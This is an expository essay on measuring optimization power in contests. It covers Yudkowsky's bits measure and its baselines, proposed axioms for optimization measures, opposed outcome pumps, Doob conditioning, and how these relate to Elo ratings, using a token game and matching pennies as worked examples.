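Now suppose that only Bob learns, while Alice knows his rule and plans around it. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, NeurIPS 2024) calculates how much Alice gains from this knowledge when Bob uses multiplicative weights. His learning rate η sets how strongly he reacts to past results.

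In continuous time the answer is exact. Say Bob has m options and begins by giving them equal probability, and let u₁ to uₘ be Alice's average payoffs from some strategy against each of them. If she keeps to that strategy for a time T, her total payoff is

(1/η) · [ln m − ln(e^(−ηTu₁) + … + e^(−ηTuₘ))].

She cannot do better than to choose the strategy that maximises this expression and never change it. Her earnings at each moment are the rate of change of a quantity that depends only on Bob's running totals, so her total earnings depend only on where those totals start and end. A constant strategy with the same average as a changing one leaves Bob with the same final totals, and so earns her the same amount.

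In ordinary matching pennies, with a win worth 1, Alice's best strategy is the fair coin and her total is T/2, so she gains nothing from knowing Bob's rule. If Bob can also forfeit, he starts by forfeiting a third of the time, and Alice collects extra wins while he learns not to. In a long contest, the extra wins total ln(3/2)/η, or about 4 when the learning rate η is 0.1. More generally, her total gain above the value of the game never exceeds ln(m)/η, however long they play.

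Discrete rounds give Alice a second source of profit, because Bob reacts one round late. Suppose she shows heads in every odd round and tails in every even round. In the first round Bob tosses a fair coin. After seeing heads, he leans toward tails in the second round, just as Alice switches to tails. His running totals are then level again, and the cycle repeats. Alice wins half of the odd rounds and a fraction e^η/(1 + e^η) of the even ones, where η is the learning rate. Overall, she wins 51.2% of rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and 61.6% at a learning rate of 1. Unlike the profit from forfeits, this profit continues for as long as they play.

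Bob can reduce this loss by learning more slowly. At a rate of 0.01, the alternation earns Alice about 12 extra wins in 10,000 games instead of 125, but Bob gives away about 40 wins instead of 4 before he stops forfeiting. If he sets his rate to suit the length of the contest, his low regret ensures that her advantage per game shrinks toward zero as the contest gets longer. The simple learner at the end of the previous section lacks this guarantee.

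Alice's alternating sequence would lose every game to an opponent who noticed the pattern and win only half against one who kept tossing a fair coin, so her 51.2% is not a sign of general skill.

When the players' interests are not completely opposed, it can be hard to work out how best to exploit a known learner. Assos and colleagues consider a learner who always picks the option that would have done best so far. They construct games in which the player exploiting this learner can collect the maximum payoff only by tracing a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a route. Their proof concerns the difference between the maximum payoff and a payoff one unit lower, so it leaves open whether a fast method could come close to the maximum in a long game.

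## Optimization power in bits, and what counts as no optimization

To tell how much Alice contributed to her score against a particular Bob, we need to know how she would have done without trying. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* bases a measure on this comparison.

The measure needs two things besides the result. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. The other is a baseline, the distribution of outcomes we would expect if the optimizer were absent or idle. If the agent brings about outcome x, its optimization power is

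OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P₀ is the probability under the baseline. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the baseline probability is half as large. With eight equally likely outcomes, the best one earns 3 bits, the second best earns 2, and the worst earns 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. So in a game that can only end in a win or a loss, the loser always gets 0 bits.

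The formula scores a single result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) extends it to an action with uncertain results by averaging the bits over the outcomes the action might produce.

### A match against random play

*A universal score for optimizers* (2018) reads the measure as a match between the agent and a bot that picks its actions at random. The aim was a scale on which one could say that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, is better at Go than IBM's Deep Blue was at chess. If an agent with utility function u takes action a, its "C-score" is

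C = −log₂ (number of actions at least as good as a / number of all actions).

The fraction is the probability that the random bot does at least as well as the agent. Moving from the top 10% of actions to the top 1% adds as much to the score as moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. How much computation the agent uses doesn't affect the score.

The essay also describes a paradox in which an agent's score keeps rising even though it only repeats one fairly good choice. The agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its payoff. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it scores 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, 15 of the 100 possible pairs total at least 16, so it scores 2.7 bits. With three rounds it scores 3.6 bits, and with ten rounds 8.5. The score rises because random picks average out over more rounds, so a random player becomes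 less likely to average 8 or more.

A commenter suggested replacing the bot that picks random actions with one that runs a random computer program, where shorter programs are more likely. The program "always pick 9" then has some fixed probability and beats the agent however many rounds they play. If that probability is one in a million, the agent can never score more than about 20 bits. The drawback is that the score depends on the programming language, which determines which programs are short.

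Yudkowsky had noticed something similar about Deep Blue. Its programmers wrote it once, but the program has to search for good moves in every game. He concluded that people are impressed by something more complicated than optimization power. For a long run of play, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) finds no obviously right way to divide the run into episodes or to combine their scores.

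The C-score also depends on how we list the actions. In matching pennies, suppose Bob shows heads 60% of the time and Alice always shows heads, which is her best response. If her only options are "heads" and "tails", she scores 1 bit. If her options are all the probabilities of showing heads from 0 to 1, a random choice almost never does as well, so her score is infinite. If Bob plays perfectly, by tossing a fair coin, all her strategies win half the time and score 0.

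### Which players to idle

Yudkowsky's essay measures how surprising a result would be if there were "no optimization processes around", which in a contest means idling both players. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), instead measures how improbable it is that an agent would get what it wants if only that agent's optimization process were absent, which leaves the opponent playing. The two readings agree when there is only one optimizer, but they give very different numbers in a contest.

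Take the token game with strengths 3 and 2. If both players idle, A wins half the time, so a win earns A 1 bit. If only A idles, A wins once in 33 games, so a win earns log₂(33), or about 5.0 bits. (An idle A would also need 33 games on average to get one win, which is why an imaginary device that resets time until A wins offers another way to picture these bits.)

The next table keeps A's strength at 3 and varies B's.

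| B's strength | 1 (idle) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 99.6% | 88.4% | 50% | 19.2% |
| Both idle: bits for a win by A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both idle: A's expected bits | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only A idle: bits for a win by A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Only A idle: A's expected bits | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

If both players are idle in the baseline, A's expected bits equal its chance of winning, and A gets no more bits for beating a strong opponent than for beating an idle one. If only A is idle in the baseline, A gets more bits for beating a stronger B but wins less often, so its expected bits rise until B's strength is about 2.4 and then fall. Both results depend on B's strength even though A stays the same, so neither version measures a property of A alone.

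B's figures are calculated the same way. If B idles while A plays, B wins one game in 244, so B is credited with 7.9 bits for a win. At strength 2, B wins only 11.6% of its games against A and gets no credit for the rest, so its expected credit is 0.9 bits. A's is 4.5 bits. Although the game is zero-sum, both expected credits are positive, and they add up to 5.4 bits.

The two players' optimization figures don't cancel because they come from different comparisons. Each player's figure comes from comparing the actual game with one in which that player idles and the opponent plays. Each player wins more often by playing than it would by idling. "Zero-sum" means only that one player's gain is the other's loss when we compare the same two situations for both players.

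Measuring both players against a game in which both idle gives them a common baseline. The total is then always 1 bit, because every game has one winner. Subtracting half a bit from each player would make the two figures sum to zero. But the total is constant only because the token starts in the middle. If it starts one step closer to A's end, an idle A beats an idle B 60% of the time. A then earns 0.74 bits for a win and B earns 1.32, so the total depends on who wins.

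When only the measured player idles, two equal players also seem to gain power together as they improve. Each expects 0.5 bits when both have strength 1, 4.0 bits at strength 3, and 8.3 bits at strength 10, though each wins half the games in every case. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* studies a different quantity, which depends on how well an agent can expect to do across many possible goals. In constant-sum games, this quantity instead becomes scarcer and closer to constant-sum as agents become more advanced, so that one agent can have more only if the others have less.

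The problem with repeated games arises again when A and B play a match. Suppose they play 100 games, and A wins 88 and B wins 12, about as their strengths predict. We can score each game separately and add up the bits, or treat the number of wins as a single outcome.

| Scoring method | Bits for A | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both idle, games scored separately | 88 | 12 |
| Both idle, match scored as a whole | 50 | 0 |
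| Only the measured player idle, games scored separately | 444 | 95 |
| Only the measured player idle, match scored as a whole | 395 | 46 |

Scoring the match as a whole lowers every figure, because a player can win 88 games out of 100 in many orders. B's figure drops to zero in the second row because an idle B facing an idle A would almost certainly win more than 12 games. B gets no credit by that standard, even though an idle player in its place would have won about one game in 244.

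The number of bits also differs slightly from the strength of the evidence that someone was optimizing. Yudkowsky presents highly optimized events as strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values, since we should compare how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one, not how probable a result at least this good is. If every optimizer that might exist achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer. In the token game the correction is small. Against a B of strength 2, A's win is 29 times as probable if A has strength 3 as if A is idle, slightly less than the factor of 33 that the bits imply.

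### Forgetting a player

Demski finds the baseline artificial. He takes up Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To measure the friend's power in bits, we might imagine the friend turning at random at every junction. But Yudkowsky expects to arrive in good time whichever way they turn, because he believes the friend is competently driving to the airport. The random baseline therefore doesn't match what he expects to happen after a left or right turn.

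To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is a capable driver while keeping everything else he knows about the city, the car and the roads. People can often do this, but Demski doubts that anyone could write down a general procedure for it, and suspects that such a procedure would need an "agency detector" to locate the agent before removing it. If so, we can use the measure to check a guess about where an agent is, but not to find one.

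A commenter replied that people seem to make such comparisons easily. For example, one can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the friend's place. The commenter also argued that needing a baseline is not a defect, because optimization only means anything relative to some other expectation. Demski agreed that people can make these comparisons but still doubted that mathematics could capture them without an agent detector.

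Contests such as chess avoid part of this problem, since their rules identify the players. But the rules don't specify how an idle player behaves. If an idle chess player forfeits, its chance of winning is zero, so a real player's win would count as infinitely many bits. If it instead makes random legal moves, it could beat Stockfish, but so rarely that a real player's win against Stockfish would still count as an enormous number of bits. The token game has a milder form of the same problem. If we gave an idle player strength ½ instead of 1, A's win against a B of strength 2 would count as 10.0 bits instead of 5.0, though the actual game would be the same. Idling both players avoids this, because two equally idle players each win half the time whatever strength we give them.

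Another commenter, responding to MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, objected that probabilities describe what someone knows. The better we understand how an agent works, the less its success surprises us, so more knowledge would seem to make it less of an optimizer. The reply was that the baseline probabilities are those of an imagined observer who believes no optimizer is present, so our knowledge of the real optimizer does not enter the calculation. This answers the objection only if we can say what else the imagined observer believes, including, in a contest, what they believe about the opponent.

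### Difficulty and the environment

Another objection in the same discussion is that if the baseline treats all possible states of the world as equally likely, getting a taco earns the same number of bits in Berkeley, where it is easy, as in a desert, where it is hard. Under the same baseline, pressing a button that produces a taco would earn a very different score from pressing one beside it that produces the best possible world, though both are equally easy to press.

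A baseline that reflects the surroundings helps. A taco is less likely to turn up by itself in the desert, so getting one there counts as more bits of optimization. But the commenter doubted that this solves the problem, because working out the right baseline amounts to working out what makes one task harder than another, which is roughly what we wanted to measure.

In a contest, most of the difficulty comes from the opponent. A baseline in which only A idles includes this difficulty, so A's win earns 5.0 bits against a B of strength 2 and 1 bit against an idle B. It seems reasonable to give more credit for beating a better opponent, but this makes A's bits depend partly on B.

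Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised other doubts in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He asked what exactly a "random try" is, and pointed out that the measure reflects how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better, and he saw little to fear in such an AI.

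Some commenters thought this was as it should be. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The limit comes from the problem, not from a failing of the optimizer. Similarly, in the token game, raising A's strength from 2 to 3 against an idle B only raises its win rate from 97.0% to 99.6%.

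A different comment casts doubt on whether bits measure difficulty. Solving 5 + x = 12 is easy, but finding values that make a long logical formula true can be extremely hard, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. We can still choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Both solutions then count as the same number of bits, because the measure depends on how rare a good outcome is. The difficulty of finding one also depends on the problem's structure.

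One participant in that discussion accepted that a simple algorithm might have immense optimization power when left alone, but added that its power would fall close to zero if competent agents tried to stop it. They also agreed that a single figure "floating platonically above the agent" would be a mistake. Another commenter suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end, on the assumption that an optimizer with a much higher rank would nearly always win.

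Later in 2012, Armstrong considered measuring a system's "opposed" power, meaning its optimization power when people are trying to stop it. He noticed that a capable system with a nearly unachievable goal would score low, and wondered whether the difference between its ordinary and opposed power would be more informative. In the token game, the sign of that difference depends on the baseline. When B goes from idle to strength 2, A's expected bits fall by 0.1 if both players are idle in the baseline, but rise by 3.5 if only A is idle.

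### Requirements for a measure

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to give optimization a precise unit, as Claude Shannon did for information. They wanted a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, which Yudkowsky's ranking ignores. But utility scales are arbitrary, as Demski's four versions of matching pennies showed, so the measure must not change when someone rescales the utilities.

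They tried measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome, then asking what share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from that point, comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. But anyone can then lower an agent's score as far as they like by adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one that has no chance of happening. They also looked at a proposal by John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, which turns a utility function into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility, so doubling the utility scale doubles the difference in bits.

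In a follow-up three months later they listed what a good measure should do. Let p be the default distribution, which is their name for the baseline, let pₐ be the distribution of outcomes after action a, and let u be the utility function. Their six formal requirements are:

1. Small changes in p, pₐ or u change the measure only slightly.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the measure the same.
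3. So does adding a constant to u.
4. The measure is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action that gives higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions by a lottery, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their chances in the lottery.

A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should offer more than expected utility does.

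They then proved that the first six requirements nearly rule out the seventh. A measure meets all six only if it is the expected value of u after the action, on a scale whose zero is the expected utility under p. The lottery requirement forces the measure to be the average of some score attached to each outcome. Because higher expected utility has to mean a higher measure, these scores must rank every lottery exactly as u does. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions rank every lottery the same way only if one is a rescaled version of the other. The fourth requirement then fixes the zero point.

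The choice of unit remains open and may depend on p and u in complicated ways, so they call the result only moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six. The simplest unit is the difference in utility between two particular outcomes. In the token game, these are a win and a loss, so the measure is the change in the player's chance of winning.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the two rescaling requirements and the lottery requirement, but fails the other three. It jumps when two outcomes become equally good. With three equally likely outcomes, the best scores 1.6 bits, but its score drops to 0.6 once the second best improves enough to tie with it. The measure also gives credit for doing nothing. If both players of the token game idle, each wins half its games and scores 1 bit per win, for an average of half a bit per game.

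The measure also doesn't always rise with expected utility. If the baseline makes a win, a draw and a loss in chess equally likely, a player who draws all of 100 games gets 50 points and 58 bits. A player who wins 50 and loses 50 also gets 50 points, but 79 bits. If a draw counted for slightly more than half a point, the first player would have the higher score but still fewer bits.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the lottery requirement instead. His idea is to measure how much an action disturbs the world, and to give credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. Anything beyond that is wasted motion. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the relative entropy D(p‖p′), which is the average of log₂(p/p′) over outcomes drawn from p. The optimization power of an action that raises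 expected utility is then

the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all p′ with at least as much expected utility as pₐ.

If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a magnitude equal to the smallest disturbance that would restore the original expected utility. This measure meets the other five formal requirements.

In the token game, with strengths 3 and 2, the three measures give the following figures.

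| Measure | Both idle: A, B | Only the measured player idle: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's expected bits | 0.88, 0.12 | 4.46, 0.92 |
| Change in the chance of winning | +0.38, −0.38 | +0.85, +0.11 |
| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | +0.64, −0.48 | +2.82, +0.15 |

The two players' scores cancel only when they measure the change in the chance of winning, and only if the players share a baseline. Garrabrant's measure gives B a negative score in that case, as one might expect for the losing side, but the two scores don't cancel. Relative entropy depends on direction, so moving A's chance of winning from 50% to 88% counts as a larger disturbance than moving it back. Every figure in the last column is positive. A better formula would therefore still require choosing a baseline.

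### The opponent in the default distribution

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe the default distribution as our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act or if we take some default action. They add in a footnote that it could also be our beliefs before we act. Their setting has a single decision-maker, so an opponent can appear only as part of those beliefs, and the definition doesn't specify whether that opponent is playing or idle.

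The footnote's version gives a strange result in a contest. Before the game begins, an observer who knows the players' strengths gives A an 88.4% chance of winning. If we use this forecast as the default distribution, the game changes nothing in expectation, so any measure that meets the fourth requirement assigns both players zero optimization power. The result changes only if the observer disregards the players' strengths, and then Demski's objection applies again.

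Even if the opponent keeps playing, we still have to decide whether it may respond to the other player's idleness. Suppose Alice's default action in matching pennies is to leave her coin lying heads up. If Bob shows heads 60% of the time out of habit, this default would win her 60% of the games, so each actual win counts as 0.74 bits. If Bob instead notices that the coin never moves, he would show tails every time, so her baseline chance of winning would be zero and each actual win would count as infinitely many bits. The token game avoids this question only because B's strength stays the same whatever A does.

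## Two outcome pumps with opposite aims

To measure a player's power in bits, we have to decide how that player behaves when idle. This is easier for an outcome pump, because an idle pump is one that is off. The outcome pump is an imaginary device that Yudkowsky described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner sets it to "heads" and then flips a coin, she sees heads. In Yudkowsky's story, a future that ends in a reset never happens, so the owner isn't erasing earlier versions of herself.

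The pump needs a sensor that can recognise the outcome, but it needs no plan and no understanding of the world. Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with his mother trapped inside. The man sets his pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The explosion meets the specification, though a human rescuer would never consider it. Yudkowsky's point was that a safe wish would have to include the whole of human morality. The story also shows that a device can be very powerful without being intelligent.

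Devin (2013), in *Thermodynamics of Time Machines*, reaches a similar view of computers with access to a time machine. Such a computer could generate random bits, run a program that checks whether they solve a problem, and use the time machine to favour the histories in which they do. It would need a way to check answers but no method for finding them, and Devin compares it to "an extremely lucky guesser".

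The obvious baseline for a lone pump is what ordinary physics would do with the pump off. If the target has probability p under that baseline, hitting it takes −log₂ p bits of optimization on Yudkowsky's measure. This calculation doesn't involve an opponent unless the target is a victory over someone, in which case p already reflects how well that person plays.

These bits describe the target more than the pump, since a perfect pump could hit any target that physics allows. Yudkowsky's pump is imperfect, and if the target is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the target occurs. Suppose each attempted reset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing. The pump then brings about a one-in-a-thousand event roughly half the time, but a one-in-a-million event only about one time in a thousand. We can measure this limit without reference to a target by defining the pump's strength as −log₂(1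 − r), where r is the probability that it resets an unwanted outcome. Here the strength is 10 bits.

Yudkowsky also lets the owner choose reset probabilities, through a setting he calls the "future function". If the pump resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. An owner who wants as much money as possible from a mysterious cash machine can make a reset slightly less likely for each larger sum. In his example, a $10 payout avoids a reset one time in 100 million and a $100 payout one time in 10 million, so the pump favours the larger payout by a factor of ten. The original essay thus includes graded resets, and even a coin that can trigger a reset on either side, but it has only one owner and no conflict.

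### When both pumps are certain

Suppose A and B play a game that one of them must win, and each has a perfect pump. A's pump resets every history in which A loses, and B's pump resets every history in which A wins, so no history survives. A's share of the surviving histories is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This doesn't mean that the players tie or that each has a one-half chance of winning.

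Physicists who model time travel have faced the same problem. Some represent a time machine by post-selection, which means running an ordinary process and keeping only the runs that end in a required way. Devin notes that when the required ending becomes impossible, no runs are left. He avoids this by assuming that the time machine sometimes makes errors, so that some runs always remain.

Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *Closed timelike curves via post-selection*, tested which outcomes remain in such a case. They simulated a photon sent back a few billionths of a second to "kill" its earlier self, using an optical plate that could flip the photon's state with adjustable accuracy. They kept only the runs in which the photon entering the simulated time machine matched the one that had come out, and two probes recorded whether the plate had flipped the state in between. Disagreement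 between the probes would have meant a successful killing. In the runs they kept, its probability was 0.01 ± 0.04. The photon survived because the plate had failed to flip its state. As they made the plate more accurate, fewer runs met the condition.

Nearly perfect pumps would likewise leave only the histories in which one of them failed. Suppose A's pump fails to reset a loss once in a million times, and B's fails to reset a win by A once in a thousand. If the game is otherwise even, A wins 1,000 times for every loss, because B's pump fails 1,000 times as often. As both pumps become more reliable, A's odds can approach any number, depending on how fast each failure rate falls, so the odds are undefined when both pumps are perfect.

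The two perfect pumps can also both work if the game can end in a draw and each pump resets only its owner's losses. Every surviving game is then a draw. Yudkowsky's story contains a grim version of this. The pump in it has a "regret button", and a future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to be reset. After the explosion, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. The surviving history satisfies the conditions about his mother and the button without serving the purpose of either.

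### Graded pumps

We can work out what happens with two opposed pumps from Yudkowsky's rules, though he doesn't discuss this case. Let p be the probability that A wins when both pumps are off. A's pump resets the game with probability r_A when A loses, and B's pump resets it with probability r_B when A wins. Each reset restarts the game under the same conditions.

In any one run, A wins and the result survives with probability p(1 − r_B). A loses and the result survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − r_A). The remaining runs lead to a reset, and the same two probabilities apply to the next attempt. However many resets there are, A's odds of winning the surviving game are therefore

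p(1 − r_B) / [(1 − p)(1 − r_A)].

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the products into sums. If s_A = −log₂(1 − r_A) and s_B = −log₂(1 − r_B) are the strengths of the two pumps, then

log-odds of a win by A = log₂[p/(1 − p)] + s_A − s_B.

The first term is what the log-odds would be with both pumps off. Each bit of strength in A's pump doubles A's odds, and each bit in B's pump halves them. If A owns two pumps, their strengths add, because A loses only if both pumps fail to prevent it. Devin finds a similar result for time machines that work together, where N machines with error rate k act like a single machine with error rate kᴺ.

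Suppose the game is even with both pumps off. Let A's pump have 3 bits and B's have 2, so that A's pump resets seven in eight of A's losses and B's resets three in four of A's wins. A's odds of winning are then (1/4)/(1/8), or 2 to 1. The odds would also be 2 to 1, from 1/(1/2), if A's pump had 1 bit and B's were off.

The average number of runs is 1 divided by the probability that a run survives. With 3 and 2 bits, a run survives with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × ⅛ = 3/16, so it takes about 5.3 runs on average to get a result. The table compares this with other settings.

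| Strength of A's pump | Strength of B's pump | A's chance of winning | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0 bits (off) | 2/3 | 1.3 |
| 3 bits | 2 bits | 2/3 | 5.3 |
| 23 bits | 22 bits | 2/3 | 5.6 million |
| 3 bits | 0 bits (off) | 8/9 | 1.8 |
| 0 bits (off) | 2 bits | 1/5 | 1.6 |

In the first three rows, the players would see identical results. Nobody inside the surviving history can count the runs, because by Yudkowsky's account the others never happened. The physicists in the photon experiment could count the runs they discarded only because they were outside the simulated time machine.

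### Undefined or only hidden

Each pump has a strength of its own, but the results in the first three rows show only that A's pump is 1 bit stronger than B's. A's pump resets seven losses in eight, regardless of what pump B has. Turning B's pump off would show this, because A would then win eight games in nine instead of two in three.

When two opposed pumps are both perfect, the question of who wins has no answer, so further evidence would not help. When A wins two games in three against B, the question of how strong A's pump is does have an answer, but we need evidence from outside their games to find it. "Optimization power exists only relative to an opponent" could mean that a player has no power of its own, or it could make the much weaker claim that games against one opponent can't reveal that power.

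Even the second claim depends on the game having only two results. Suppose that a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely with both pumps off, and that each pump still resets only its owner's losses. If A's pump has a strength of 1 bit and B's has 0, 40% of surviving games are draws. If the strengths are 3 and 2 bits, 73% are. A wins twice as often as B in both cases, but someone who knew the original probabilities could now work out A's strength from the ratio of A's losses to draws, and B's from the ratio of A's wins to draws.

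The strengths would also have an observable effect if a reset took time back to before the pumps were on. Suppose the owners toss a coin to decide whether to turn on both pumps or neither, and every reset returns them to the moment before the toss. Histories with the pumps off always survive, so the coin would usually land on the side for leaving them off. With strengths of 3 and 2 bits, the owners would turn the pumps on only 3 times in 19. With strengths of 1 and 0 bits, they would do so 3 times in 7.

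### Steering without resets

Unlike an outcome pump, a chess program can't discard finished games that it has lost. It has to choose each move before it knows the result, so one might doubt that we can learn anything about real players from pumps.

The difference matters less than it seems, because a process that never resets can produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, explain how, using a classical result by the mathematician Joseph Doob. Let V(x) be the probability that a run now in state x will end in the required way. Then change the probability of each move from x to y by the factor

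V(y)/V(x).

Moves become more likely if they raise the chance of meeting the condition and less likely if they lower it. When we multiply these factors along a history, the intermediate values cancel. A history that meets the condition therefore gets its original probability divided by V at the start, and any other history gets zero. Filtering gives the same result. Coghi and Garrahan add that Doob's method changes the original process as little as the condition allows, whereas filtering is highly inefficient and often impossible in practice.

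In the token game with two idle players, A wins from position i with probability i/10. If A also has a perfect pump, Doob's method can replace it with a rule for moving the token that needs no resets. From the starting position, 5, the token moves toward A's end with probability ½ × (6/10)/(5/10), or 60%. One step from B's end, it always moves toward A's end, so it never reaches B's.

The method also works for graded pumps, if V(x) is the probability that a run now in state x will survive. With strengths of 3 and 2 bits, V(i) is (10 + i)/80. With strengths of 1 and 0 bits, it is (10 + i)/20. The rule for moving the token depends only on ratios between values of V, so it is the same in both cases. From its starting position, the token moves toward A's end 53.3% of the time. Even someone who recorded every move, not just the winner, couldn't tell the two pairs of pumps apart.

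The ordinary players of the token game also obey the difference rule, although they filter nothing. A's odds are (a/b)⁵, so A's log-odds are 5 log₂ a − 5 log₂ b. A player of strength 3 therefore affects who wins as much as a 7.9-bit pump does, and a player of strength 2 as much as a 5-bit pump. Doubling both players' strengths adds 5 bits to each and changes nothing observable. Players and pumps differ in their effect on game length. Two pumps that produced the same odds would leave the average at 25 moves, as with idle players, but A and B finish in about 19.

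Part of the objection still holds. Steering by Doob's method requires knowing V, the chance of success from every position. In chess, this is the hard part, and a pump avoids it by trying again. The method also describes how the token moves under both pumps together, without separating A's contribution to each move from B's.

A pump keeps the same reset probability whoever the opponent is. A real player may not have a fixed strength of this kind, and players of matching pennies do not. Opposed pumps show only that two optimizers can each have a definite power even when their results reveal only the difference between those powers. Chess ratings likewise use results to estimate differences in strength between players whose individual strengths nobody can measure directly.

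## Elo ratings as a measure of strength against opponents

Arpad Elo introduced his rating system for chess in about 1960, and people now also use it for Go, video games and language models. Each player gets a number R, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result of a game:

A's expected score against B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Players with equal Elo ratings each expect to score ½ per game. A player rated 100 points above the opponent expects to score 0.64, and one rated 400 points above expects to score ten times as much as the opponent.

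The Elo formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives each player a positive strength π, and A beats B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B). An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength, plus a constant.

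After each game, the system corrects the ratings by the size of its error:

A's new rating = A's old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. K sets the size of the correction. With K = 20, suppose A has 1,600 points and B has 1,500, so that A's expected score is 0.64. A gains 7.2 points for a win, loses 2.8 for a draw and loses 12.8 for a defeat. If A scores 64% against B, the gains and losses cancel out over time. Someone who already has all the results can instead fit every rating at once by choosing the ratings that make those results most probable.

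The token game follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Hamilton and colleagues show this for the same contest, which they analyse as a shoot-out won by the first team to lead by r successes. With r = 5, the strengths in the formula are a⁵ and b⁵, or 243 for A and 32 for B.

### The zero point

Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so we can add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction. A player who has never played anyone therefore has no rating, and we can't compare two groups that have never met. Even if games link all the players, some ratings may not be finite. Hamilton and colleagues quote a condition from Lester Ford (1957) that guarantees finite ratings. However we split the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other.

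We can set a zero point by choosing a reference player. If an idle player in the token game is rated 0, B is rated 602 and A is rated 954, so A is 352 points ahead of B. In chess, the reference could be a program that makes random legal moves. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on language models' answers, fixed the score of one model, Mixtral-8x7b, at 1,114. These choices only move the whole scale up or down.

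But the rating gap to a very weak reference player can be hard to measure. A beats an idle player in 243 games out of 244, so a match of 100 games has about a two-thirds chance of ending 100 to 0, and the best-fitting gap would then be infinite. It is easier to measure A against B and B against the idle player, then add the two gaps of 352 and 602 points. Connecting a random mover in chess to Stockfish would take many such steps, and the total would be meaningful only if the gaps really add up.

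A second consequence is that ratings can't measure an improvement that everyone shares. In autumn 2020, much stronger chess engines based on neural networks became freely available. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) finds that the share of draws in classical chess between humans soon rose by about four percentage points. Draws are more common among higher-rated players, so the results came to resemble those of stronger players, yet the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that a given rating came to represent a higher level of play. This fits the evidence, though players may also have learned openings that lead to draws without becoming much better at the rest of the game.

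### Points and bits

Doubling a player's odds adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, to their lead. One bit of log-odds, the unit we used for the strength of outcome pumps, therefore equals about 120 points. A's lead of 954 points over an idle player is 7.9 bits, and B's lead of 602 is 5 bits.

These differ from the bits in Yudkowsky's measure, which gave A 5.0 bits for beating B when only A idled in the baseline. That figure is almost exactly B's lead over an idle player, so it reflects B's strength. A's strength affects only how often A earns it.

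If we measure the change in A's odds instead, we get the same answer against every opponent. The table compares an idle A with an A of strength 3.

| Opponent's strength | 1 (idle) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if A idles | 50% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance of winning if A plays | 99.6% | 88.4% | 50% | 19.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 50 | 85 | 50 | 19 |
| Gain in Elo points | 954 | 954 | 954 | 954 |

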